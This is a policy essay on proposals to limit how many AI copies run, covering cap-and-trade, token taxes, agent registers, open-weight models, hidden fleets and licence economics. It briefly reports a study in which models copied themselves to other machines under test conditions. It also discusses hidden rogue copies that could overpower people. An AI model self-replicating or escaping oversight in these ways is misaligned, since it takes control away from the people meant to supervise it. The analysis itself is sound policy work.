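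The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), which campaigns against unlimited economic growth, has proposed a Limits to AI Act. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), an article by Kirsten Stade that CASSE first published, presents the act as a way to limit the threats AI poses to people and nature. Stade is concerned about losing control of AI, and about how much electricity and water data centres use and how much they pollute. These concerns call for different limits. A cap on electricity would restrain pollution reasonably well, but the number of copies could still grow as chips became more energy-efficient.

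### Tradable allowances

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose adapting a method that governments use against air pollution. Each year, a governing body would give large AI companies free allowances, each permitting a certain amount of electrical power for running models. A company could sell allowances it didn't need or save them for later years, but it would pay a heavy penalty if it used more power than its allowances permit. Training would be exempt, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all computation would damage research.

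The name suggests a fixed total, but the formula for sharing out the allowances works differently:

$$\text{allowances} = \text{FLOP the company uses} \times \text{benchmark power per FLOP} \times \text{assistance factor}$$

The benchmark represents an efficient company, and the assistance factor is normally 1. Suppose the benchmark is one megawatt for every 10,000 instances, and two companies run a million instances each. Each receives 100 allowances of one megawatt. The more efficient company needs only 80 and sells 20 to the other, which needs 120. Both keep running a million instances. If both double their business, they receive 200 allowances each and can run two million instances each.

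The scheme therefore rewards companies for using less power per operation, which Bornstein and Bedi hope will cut emissions and give small, efficient developers some extra income. The scheme would limit copies only if the benchmark fell faster than companies' efficiency improved, or if the allowances grew more slowly than the companies did.

Such a lag could determine whether a scheme has almost no effect on the number of copies or limits it severely. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the European carbon market bases allowances on a two-year average of each company's output. If an AI company's computation grew 3.3-fold per year and it received allowances for the average of the previous two years, those allowances would cover only about a fifth of the computation it wanted to do this year.

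Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that their system reduces computation. In their model, a company pays a cost $a$ for each FLOP and gets better performance from using more of them, with diminishing returns that depend on a number $k$. When it can also buy or sell the right to a FLOP at a price $b$, every FLOP it uses costs $a+b$, since it could have sold that right instead. Combining their two results gives

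$$\frac{\text{computation with trading}}{\text{computation without trading}} = \left(\frac{a}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

If $k=1$ and the right to a FLOP costs as much as the FLOP itself, the company uses 29 percent less computation. If the right costs only a tenth as much, it uses 5 percent less. The number of free allowances a company receives doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't change how much computation the company uses, only how much money it makes.

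The mathematics is correct, but the proof takes the price $b$ as given. If the governing body hands out more allowances whenever companies compute more, allowances may never be scarce enough to cost much. The model also covers a single year, so it leaves out a company's incentive to compute more now so that it receives more allowances later. It treats extra computation as a way to improve an AI model, but a company that runs more copies mainly wants to serve more customers, and the returns on that may not diminish in the same way.

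A legislature that wanted to limit copies could keep the trading but fix the total number of allowances in advance and issue them in FLOP instead of megawatts. For example, $10^{27}$ FLOP per year would support about 3 million copies running all year, at 300 billion FLOP per token and 35 tokens per second. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI alone uses about that much compute each year for inference. Like licences for metered chips, the allowances would have to expire within hours or days to limit how many copies run at once.

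The limit on the total number of copies would hold no matter which companies bought the allowances. Companies would use them for whatever earned the most, which is efficient but may not be what voters want if, for example, an advertising firm outbids a hospital.

### A tax on tokens

A tax makes each copy more expensive but lets companies decide how many to run. Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 6 August 2026, would tax tokens. The House referred it to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means.

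Under one bill, large AI companies would initially pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher, and the rates would rise with unemployment above 5 percent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, adds that the tax would begin a year after enactment and that the Treasury could suspend or adjust it in an extraordinary national emergency.

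In an op-ed for The American Prospect, Casar says the tax is meant to slow job losses and fund the jobs programme. The government could use the token counts that companies already keep for billing to calculate the tax.

At the starting rates, the effect on the number of copies would be tiny. The table uses Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million output tokens and 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday. It also includes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas, which Leddy describes in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, to tax electricity at data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity:

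| Tax | Rate | Added cost of one AI workday |
|---|---|---|
| Casar, on the value of tokens | 2% | 6 to 64 cents |
| Casar, on revenue | 3% | 10 to 96 cents |
| Salinas, on electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | 0.05 to 6 cents |

A company that has replaced a clerk with an AI model would not hire the clerk back to save a dollar a day. The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. At that pace, falling prices would cancel out a 3 percent tax in four days and a 100 percent tax in a little over three months.

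Scarce chips are another reason to expect a small tax to change little. If every chip is busy and customers are waiting, a provider will probably accept a lower profit and keep all its chips running. The tax would reduce the number of copies only if it made some of their work unprofitable or discouraged companies from buying more chips.

The tax's effect also depends on which tokens it covers. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes a tax on the tokens that companies sell, while PolicyRisk's summary refers to the tokens they process. An AI company that ran a million copies for its own research or management would owe tax on their output if the tax covers all processed tokens, but might owe nothing if it covers only tokens sold, although those copies could replace just as many workers.

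For open-weight models, the company that runs the model would pay, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That could be hard to prove, since a company can always say it never intended to hire anyone. GovAI's doubt about attributing layoffs to AI applies even more strongly to jobs that were never created.

Several other proposals would raise money from AI without charging for each copy. Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would give the public a share in the companies. The amount wouldn't depend on how many copies they ran afterwards. Senator Ron Wyden proposes taxing the gross receipts of data centre operators, so the tax would rise with the amount of computing they sell. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would raise money from AI infrastructure and deliberately avoids taxing usage directly.

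Casar's bill is unusual because its tax rate would change with the labour market. The bill uses U-4, an official unemployment measure that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. But U-4 would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI, and it wouldn't count a graduate who settled for a badly paid job after office work disappeared. Most of the bill's benefit would come from how the government spends the money, so whether a tax would be a better remedy than a limit is a separate question.

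### A register of agents

*Law at the Speed of AI*, from November 2026, proposes a register that ties every AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. If an agent creates another agent, whether a copy of itself or a specialised helper, the new one would need its own entry before it does anything. The register would list it as a child of the agent that created it. An investigator could use these entries to trace a misbehaving agent to whoever is legally responsible for it.

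Suppose a travel company registers an agent that plans trips, and the agent starts twenty copies to compare hotels. The register gains twenty entries, all under the company's name. Each copy receives a credential that grants no more authority than the first agent has. When a copy finishes its task, the system retires its entry. If the company withdraws the first agent's authority, all twenty copies lose theirs too.

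Such a register could show how many agents are active at any moment, which none of the other proposals would do, but it would not limit the number. The law would set minimum requirements for registering. Before deploying an agent, a company would decide whether the agent may create copies, how many, and whether those copies may create their own. The company could not exceed its chosen limit without changing its policy, but it could set that limit at ten million and still follow the rules.

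Governments already register cars and companies, mostly without limiting how many there are. A register can become a cap if the government issues only a limited number of registrations. Singapore does this with cars by auctioning a limited supply of certificates, and a government could do the same with AI agents once it had a register of them.

The register would count agents rather than the work they do. Its public part would hide the names of the people and companies behind each entry, which protects privacy and trade secrets, but a regulator enforcing a limit on each company would need access to those names.

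Companies would have a practical reason to register, because banks, airlines and government services could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. An unregistered copy could still use whatever hardware it had, but would find it harder to buy anything or get paid. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that the register would not stop people from copying open-weight models onto such hardware.

It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for several levels of registration. The highest level would require a bond, meaning money that the owner could lose if the agent caused harm. If the law required a separate bond for every copy, each additional copy would tie up more money. At $100 per copy, a million copies would tie up $100 million. But Werbach aims to make companies answer for their agents, and a single bond could do that for a whole group.

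Existing registers fall far short of what a limit on copies would require. The EU database lists high-risk AI systems and their providers, but it does not track what an agent does or which copies it creates. Vietnam is considering a law that would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner. Hoel and Aguirre's proposed registry has a similar purpose for agents that run companies.

### Who would set the number?

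The proposals differ in who decides and in how that decision could change:

| Proposal | Who decides | Basis | How it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's ceiling | Each jurisdiction that hosts AI | Danger from very capable systems | "Adjustable as appropriate" |
| Data centre moratorium | Congress | Whatever capacity already exists | Congress passes another law |
| Cap-and-trade | A governing body | Power used per FLOP | The benchmark falls as companies improve |
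| Casar's token tax | Congress sets the formula | Unemployment | The rate changes automatically |
| Register of agents | Each company that deploys agents | The company's own policy | The company rewrites its policy |

None of these proposals starts from the number of AI workers that an economy or a political system could absorb. A legislature concerned about jobs would have to judge that number and then convert it into an enforceable limit. Suppose the United States allowed 5 million worker-equivalents, about one for every twenty of its knowledge workers. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday and 300 billion FLOP per token, they would need between $1.4\times10^{19}$ and $1.4\times10^{20}$ FLOP/s of actual computation. If the regulator set the limit at the higher figure and the lower one was correct, companies could run ten times as much AI labour as Congress intended.

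The number 5 million would be arbitrary. No economic model gives a safe ratio of AI workers to people, and in some models a limit on copies lowers wages. A limit meant to address concerns about political power would have a different basis, such as the smallest number of copies that could run a country's essential services without human staff. Nobody has a good estimate of that number either.

A regulator could more easily measure and limit energy use. *Bank of England governor warns AI may need to be rationed* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the bank's governor, expects AI to need more power than is available. Governments would then have to choose whether healthcare, defence or some other field should get the computing. An energy limit would depend on what the grid can supply, which has little to do with how many AI workers are good for people. Bailey's warning also shows that after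 a total is set, somebody has to divide it up.

Dividing a total limit among companies would give officials a lot of power over individual companies. In Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, the governing body can use an "assistance factor" to increase one company's allowances and reduce another's, for instance to reward clean energy or punish monopolistic behaviour. Companies would have good reason to lobby over these adjustments. An auction would give officials less opportunity to favour particular companies, but Bornstein and Bedi reject selling allowances because they think companies would move abroad to avoid the cost.

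Revising the number by ordinary legislation would probably be too slow for an industry that grows this fast. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bills by Sanders and Casar before it ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Casar's formula avoids this delay because the tax rate would change without a new vote. A copy limit could work similarly if Congress wrote the method into law and let an agency update the inputs every few months. The agency would test current models on a sample of real jobs, measure the computation they used for each day's work, and adjust the ceiling to match. Companies would have a strong interest in which jobs the agency chose, because a sample full of difficult work would raise the measured FLOP per worker-equivalent and therefore the ceiling for everyone.

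## Would a limit survive open models, foreign operators and more efficient software?

A limit of ten million copies would achieve little if another ten million ran where the law doesn't reach. Some of those would be copies of open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's permission, and some would run abroad. More efficient software is a different problem because it lets permitted chips do more work every year without anyone breaking the rule.

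### Models that nobody can withdraw

DeepSeek can cap a customer at 500 simultaneous requests on its own servers, but it can't limit how many copies someone runs after downloading its weights. The British government's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer releases the weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

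How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. AISI measured a gap in hacking of four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months for GLM 5.3's hacking skills in October, and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

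*How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't see. Developers can more easily tune a model to a public test, so the private figure is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. Still, a model ten months behind can be very useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

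Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has about 2.78 trillion weights and uses about 103 billion of them for each token, according to AMD. It fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which the cloud company Spheron offered for $53.92 an hour in November. Scaling the earlier figures for a 72-chip rack to this server's speed and this model's size gives an estimate of roughly 100 to 600 instances running at once. Renting the server for a year at that price would cost about $470,000, which a medium-sized company could afford.

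Older chips can also run Kimi K3, one of the best open models. Spheron lists a set of 32 H100s for $70.40 an hour, and vLLM's guide to running the model, *Kimi K3*, includes a tested setup with two servers of H200s. A rule that applied only to newly made chips would therefore miss a lot of hardware that can already run it.

How many instances would escape a limit depends mainly on whom it binds. On the assumptions used earlier for Aguirre's ceiling, one H100-equivalent runs about 9 to 57 instances. If a law had bound only the five largest developers at the end of 2025, everyone else's chips could have run 90 to 560 million instances of open models. A compute cap on all large operators would cover most of those chips, because it applies no matter whose weights the operators run. The only instances to escape would then be those on chips the regulator doesn't know about or on machines too small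 for the law to cover.

### Operators in other countries

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger could run about 0.8 to 4.6 million instances, and Colossus 2 about 11 to 65 million.

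A comparison of two sites can't represent two countries, but chip sales show a similar gap. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100. Together they have less computing power than Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly 4% of Nvidia's.

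China is still building AI data centers. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projection for a building at Horinger that will use the same chips implies that each has about half the computing power of an H100. The new site would then have about as much computing power as Horinger has now.

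If the United States alone froze its capacity at the end-2025 level of about 11.5 million H100-equivalents, China, which had about 1.6 million, would need another ten million to overtake it. That would take about 20 months if China's capacity grew 3.3-fold per year, like the world's, but Huawei's factories can't make nearly that many in that time. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China can supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

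For the next few years, the number of instances China could run outside a limit depends largely on American export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Those chips could run about 28 to 170 million instances.

A limit adopted by the United States alone would leave about 28 percent of the world's AI compute uncovered. At the end of 2025, that was enough for roughly 42 to 250 million instances. If China joined, 18 percent would remain, enough for 27 to 160 million. These figures understate the importance of China's participation, because China is building a chip industry that American export controls can slow but not stop. Most other countries buy chips that American companies design, so the United States could make compliance a condition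 of sale.

### Better software under a fixed cap

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of reaching the same benchmark score at different times between April 2024 and November 2025. For the most cost-effective models, it fell five- to tenfold per year, partly because hardware got cheaper and sellers cut their profit margins. To remove these effects, they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies sell at close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost about threefold per year.

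Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines this estimate with three others based on model training and arrives at 2.5-fold per year. The plausible range is about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

If the computation needed for a fixed task falls by a factor $g$ each year, then after $t$ years

$$\text{work allowed by a fixed cap} = g^t \times \text{work allowed at the start}$$

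If the computation needed for a given amount of work halves each year ($g = 2$), a fixed cap allows eight times as much work after three years. The regulator would have to halve the cap every year to hold the amount of work steady.

| Efficiency gain per year | Work allowed by a fixed cap after three years | Cap needed to hold the work steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 times as much | 30% of the original |
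| 2-fold | 8 times | 12.5% |
| 2.5-fold | 16 times | 6.4% |
| 3-fold | 27 times | 3.7% |
| 7.5-fold | about 420 times | 0.2% |

With yearly halving, Aguirre's ceiling would have to fall from about 50,000 H100-equivalents to about 6,300 within three years. A company at the ceiling would then own some 44,000 H100-equivalents that it couldn't legally use, and somebody would have to make sure they stayed off or were sold to a permitted buyer.

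The regulator would also have to revise the cap often. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold per year, it improves by about 8 percent a month. A cap revised annually would be two and a half times too loose by the end of the year, while one revised quarterly would be at most about 26 percent too loose.

A cap on rated FLOP/s also misses some improvements in hardware. By Epoch AI's figures, each unit of rated speed now supports about 1.8 times as many agents as it did a year ago. If this continued alongside a 2.5-fold gain from software, the cap would have to shrink by more than three-quarters each year to keep the number of agents constant.

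### When each copy can do more

These calculations assume that operators keep doing the same tasks at the same quality. But many switch to better models, which tend to need more computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models has been rising 3- to 18-fold per year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Kimi K3 uses about three times as many weights per token as Kimi K2.6, so an operator who switched from K2.6 to K3 under a fixed compute cap could run only about a third as many instances.

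The number of copies running under a fixed cap can fall while the amount of work they do rises. A regulator would then have to raise the cap to keep the number of copies steady, or lower it to keep the amount of work steady.

Tadepalli's model of AI research helps to separate two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, written $\alpha$. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. If there are $L$ human researchers and the chips do the work of $X$ more, then

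$$\text{research output} \le \min\left\{L+X,\ \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}\right\}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily one kind of task can substitute for another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. With 1,000 researchers and an AI that can do half of all tasks, output can't exceed the equivalent of about 5,900 researchers, no matter how many copies run, because people become the bottleneck on the other half. If the AI can do 80 percent of tasks, this bound rises to about 62,000.

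But if the chips do the work of only 1,000 researchers, total output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, even if the AI can do nearly everything. Greater capability only spreads the same compute over more tasks. A limit that held $X$ steady would therefore still restrain total output as the models became more versatile. Holding $X$ steady is difficult, though, because Tadepalli counts doing a task better as a gain in efficiency. A copy that writes a program twice as good with the same compute raises $X$ as much as a second copy would.

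The permitted copies could also work on making AI more efficient. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has recently grown 1.07 times as fast as the research effort behind it. If that ratio stays above 1 and capability also improves fast enough, each round of research speeds up the next, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. This happened in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability, and the simulations leave out the compute needed for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck. But if progress did accelerate this way, a law that halved the cap every year would fall further behind the efficiency gains each year.

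### Can a large fleet stay hidden?

Cottier and Bye estimated the size of the Horinger campus from commercial satellite images. They identified the type and size of the cooling units and calculated how much heat the units could remove to estimate how much power the computers could use. One of the campus's three zones has so few cooling towers that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. In the other two, water vapour above a tower and coloured traces of moving fan blades showed which buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was operating in June 2025, so anyone watching the site had 20 months' warning.

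The satellite images are much less useful for checking an exact number. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei declared 81,000 and ran 141,000, both figures would fit the satellite evidence, and the undeclared 60,000 could support 0.6 to 3.4 million instances.

Horinger's computers use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, excluding cooling. At that rate, hidden fleets of different sizes would need the following:

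| Hidden instances | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 to 110 | 40 to 220 kilowatts |
| 100,000 | 1,800 to 11,000 | 4 to 22 megawatts |
| 1 million | 18,000 to 110,000 | 40 to 220 megawatts |
| 10 million | 180,000 to 1.1 million | 370 megawatts to 2.2 gigawatts |

Ten million instances in one place would be very hard to hide. A site running 100,000 could pass for a factory or an ordinary data centre, and the hardware for 1,000 would fit in a room. An operator could also divide a million instances among dozens of small sites, since the instances don't need fast connections with each other.

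The operator would still have to get the chips. A million instances would take about 23,000 to 140,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, or 3 to 15 percent of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026. An inspector with complete sales records would probably notice 15 percent missing but might not notice 3 percent, and no such records exist for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a scheme for identifying customers, the American government can't know how China uses its compute.

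Hiding a fleet will also get easier as software improves. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold per year, a fleet that needs 100 megawatts today could do the same work with about 6 megawatts in three years.

Some hidden copies might not have a human operator. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that some models could copy themselves to other machines under test conditions, though AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.

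### How much leakage is too much?

A small number of illegal copies would lower wages only slightly. Suppose a country allows as many AI worker-equivalents as it has human workers, and another 5 percent run illegally. By the wage equation used earlier, with labour's exponent at 0.65 and everything else unchanged, pay would be about 0.9 percent lower than under perfect compliance, or about $430 a year on a salary of $50,000. The loss could be much greater in a particular trade if most of the illegal copies worked in it.

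Failing to update the cap would do far more damage than cheating. If the computation needed for a day's work halved each year and the cap stayed the same, the permitted chips would do eight times as much work after three years. Wages would then be about 41 percent lower than if the regulator had kept the amount of AI work steady. A government that wanted to protect jobs should therefore worry more about updating the cap than about catching every cheat.

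The same is true if the aim is to keep institutions dependent on people, as Kulveit and colleagues would want. A government that needs a million human officials can't replace them with a 5 percent leak, but it might be able to with eight times the permitted AI labour.

Security is different because a few copies can do serious harm. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so $10,000 would pay for more than 200 attempts. GLM-5.2 got stuck about a third of the way through, even though the network had no active defenders, so it is not yet a great danger to a well-defended company. But a better open model could be, and an attacker would need only a few instances of it, too few for any copy limit to realistically prevent.

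If the fear is that AI systems could overpower people, the ratio of hidden to permitted copies also matters, because people could use permitted copies to find and resist the hidden ones. A rogue group with 200,000 copies would face 500 times as many if the law permitted 100 million, but only five times as many if it permitted one million. A strict limit could therefore make a successful cheat more powerful. A government could exempt its own defenders, but it would then have a large AI workforce that nobody else could match, which is dangerous if that government wants to stay in power illegally.

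## What would a limit cost, and are there better remedies?

An effective copy limit would deprive people of some of the help that AI running on the world's chips could provide. It would also make each permitted copy more valuable, and somebody would collect that extra value. Taxes, shared ownership or reserved jobs might address some of the same worries with fewer drawbacks.

### Work that would go undone

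*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's own research institute, estimates how much AI could add to American output by 2030. It gives no probabilities for its three scenarios. The shares of work and the unemployment rates below are from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The dollar figures assume an American economy of $30 trillion, about its present size.

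| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks AI does | Extra output | In dollars per year | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | $0.5 trillion | little change |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | $2.5 trillion | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% | $9.6 trillion | nearly 12% |

A complete ban on AI would eliminate all of its benefits. Halving the number of instances would probably eliminate much less than half of them, because operators would give up the least valuable work first.

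These figures leave out most of what people do with AI at home. A parent who asks a chatbot to explain a hospital letter adds almost nothing to measured output, and Korinek and colleagues put no value on such uses. But a limit could make them much more expensive. At Moonshot's price, an instance of Kimi K2.6 writing 35 tokens per second costs about 50 cents an hour. If scarcity added $5 an hour, someone who used an instance for twenty minutes a day would pay about $670 a year instead of $61, and companies could hardly keep offering free chatbots.

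The effect on research is harder to estimate. In the model, faster research raises productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical work still slows research down. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate because they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. If companies could trade licences, a laboratory whose instances were worth $50 an hour would easily outbid most other users. In medicine, a limit would probably hurt patients and clinics with little money more than well-funded drug research.

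In the extreme scenario, pay in office, sales, management and professional jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34 percent higher. A limit would therefore protect workers such as accountants partly at the expense of workers such as electricians. The State of AI points out that workers' combined income is only about half a percent higher than without AI, whereas income from capital is 81 percent higher. So by 2030 nearly all of the output lost to a limit would come out of capital owners' income.

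That suggests a limit would cost workers as a group little, unless the government would have taxed the extra capital income and shared it out. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Jack Clark argues that such fast growth would give governments options they can't imagine today. A quarter of the extra capital income would be about $2.4 trillion a year, or roughly $7,000 for each of 340 million Americans, but Congress might not vote for such a tax.

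A country that adopted a limit alone could also fall behind. If its economy grew by 2 percent a year while another grew by 15 percent, the rate that the extreme scenario reaches in 2030, the other economy would grow 43 percent relative to it in three years. China has too few chips to exploit an American limit this way soon. But American customers could buy AI services over the internet from any country with spare chips, so a limit would also need rules on imported services to keep much of the work and profit from moving abroad.

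### What a licence would be worth

Suppose a law permits 10 million instances, and each earns $5 an hour above its running cost, around the clock:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \$5 \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours} = \$438\ \text{billion per year}$$

Each licence is then worth $43,800 a year. Customers pay this money to the licence holders, so it is a transfer rather than a loss to society as a whole. Society does lose the work that the forbidden instances would have done. If Li and Bye's forecast of 33 to 171 million agents came true without a limit, and the value of each further instance fell steadily from $5 an hour to nothing, the lost work would be worth $0.5 to $3.5 trillion a year. The steady decline is only an assumption, but the estimate shows that the loss can easily exceed the value of the licences.

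A government could give the licences to existing companies for free, which would make them less likely to fight the law. If it divided the licences among the five largest developers in proportion to their compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI would get about 2.8 million, worth $124 billion a year. Customers would pay the same high prices as under an auction, because a company that uses a licence gives up the chance to sell it. Bornstein and Bedi hope that trading would help academics and small companies, whom the race for scale has pushed aside, but their scheme has no fixed total. If the total were fixed, free licences would protect the companies that are already large, because a new developer would have to buy its licences from them.

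An auction would bring the $438 billion to the government and let newcomers bid on the same terms as everyone else. Rich companies could still buy licences just to keep them from competitors, but holding half of them idle would cost at least $219 billion a year, and the price would rise as they bought. If licences expired within days, hoarders would have to keep buying new ones. The law could also cap any one company's share.

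Sharing the licences equally among 340 million Americans would give each person about 258 instance-hours a year, worth $1,290, to use or sell. If people could also sell their rights to all future hours, many poorer people probably would, and ownership would become concentrated again. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) makes the same point about giving citizens shares of capital, and concludes that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate them. A sensible rule would let people sell only the current year's hours.

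Even then, a developer with hundreds of millions of users could offer them free subscriptions in exchange for their hours, which a newcomer couldn't match. Auctioning the licences and paying everyone an equal share of the proceeds would provide the same income with less risk to competition.

Economists usually like to tax rents, which are returns above what is needed to make an activity worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that such a tax doesn't discourage the activity. Licence income is a rent, so a government could take almost all of it without reducing the number of instances any further. But the legal limit itself would do harm, because it creates the scarcity that makes licences valuable. Unimproved land, the classic source of rent, is scarce without one.

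Licence income would also create opposition to loosening the limit. If the government doubled the number of licences and the margin fell to $2 an hour, their total value would drop from $438 billion to $350 billion. Customers would gain more than the holders lost, but the holders would have more reason to lobby, whether they were companies or citizens who had come to rely on the payments.

### Five remedies and four tests

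A remedy can help with wages, with incomes from all sources, or with people's influence over institutions, and it has to be enforceable. These are rough judgements:

| Remedy | Wages | Incomes | Human influence | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy limit | Uncertain; may help some trades if strict | Depends on who gets the licences | Good only if institutions still need people | Hard, especially abroad |
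| Tax on compute or AI income | Little effect at low rates | Good if everyone gets the proceeds | Weak | Fairly easy at home, but capital can leave |
| Public or universal ownership | Little effect | Good, and grows with AI profits | Some, if shares carry votes | Fairly easy once people hold the shares |
| Roles reserved for people | Good in those roles | Little help to others | Good in courts, government and the army | Easy to see who holds a post, hard to see who decides |
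| No intervention | Good if people remain necessary | Very unequal if they don't | None | Nothing to enforce |

*AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, is the most detailed plan for limiting compute through permits. It is a recommendation, not a prediction, and aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that safety research can catch up. Governments would cap the production of computing hardware and robots, auction tradable permits to build them, and give the proceeds to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

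According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong review of the scenario, the United States would have a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots in 2032, with robot permits costing around $200,000 each. Selling all 80 million permits in one year would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. That is close to the scenario's $45,000 dividend, though according to the review, permits would probably cost more.

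This cap would still let AI systems outnumber people. It allows 250 times as many H100-equivalents as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, enough to run roughly 45 to 285 billion instances like today's. It wouldn't save jobs either. People in the scenario live on the dividend, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

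The best argument for permits is that they apply early. A company has to buy one before it builds anything, which Growiec and colleagues think makes permits harder to evade than a tax on existing hardware. A limit also restrains AI systems before they or their owners become too powerful to regulate. But countries would have to agree on numbers. The LessWrong review predicts that the robot cap would be the hardest part to negotiate, because a per-person limit would shrink China's lead and the United States would object to a limit based on existing robot numbers.

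### Taxing or owning the machines

Growiec and colleagues compare these remedies in a model where production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and instructions from people or AI. If AI becomes able to do all essential work in this model, instructions become plentiful, because software can spread to any hardware that can run it. The hardware is scarce, so its share of income rises towards 100 percent, while the shares of labour and AI software fall towards zero.

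If nearly all income comes from capital, a tax at rate $\tau$ that pays everyone an equal share of the proceeds changes inequality as follows:

$$\text{variance of incomes after tax} = (1-\tau)^2 \times \text{variance before tax}$$

A 50 percent tax cuts the variance to a quarter of its original value. A token tax does very little in the long run, because it taxes software, whose share of income is shrinking. A copy limit would change this by making permission to run software scarce, which would shift income from chip owners to licence holders. Incomes would become more equal only if the licences were more equally distributed than the chips.

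In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) defend token taxes for the earlier period, when people still consume most of what the economy produces, and outline a three-stage audit to enforce them. Korinek and Lockwood also see a role for such taxes then, but would exempt tokens that businesses use in production, since taxing those would make production less efficient. With that exemption, the tax would raise money but wouldn't make it more expensive for a business to replace a clerk with AI.

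Korinek and Lockwood would leave taxes on compute mainly for a later stage, because taxing compute now would discourage investment. By then, AI systems own most of the capital and use its output for their own purposes, so taxes on wages and human consumption no longer cover that output. The government then has to decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. In one example with fast growth, it rises to 11 percent.

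The main weakness of capital taxes is that owners can move their capital or profits abroad. Land and electricity are easier to tax because land can't move and meters already record power use. But natural resources account for less than 5 percent of all income, so taxing them might not raise enough for a long time.

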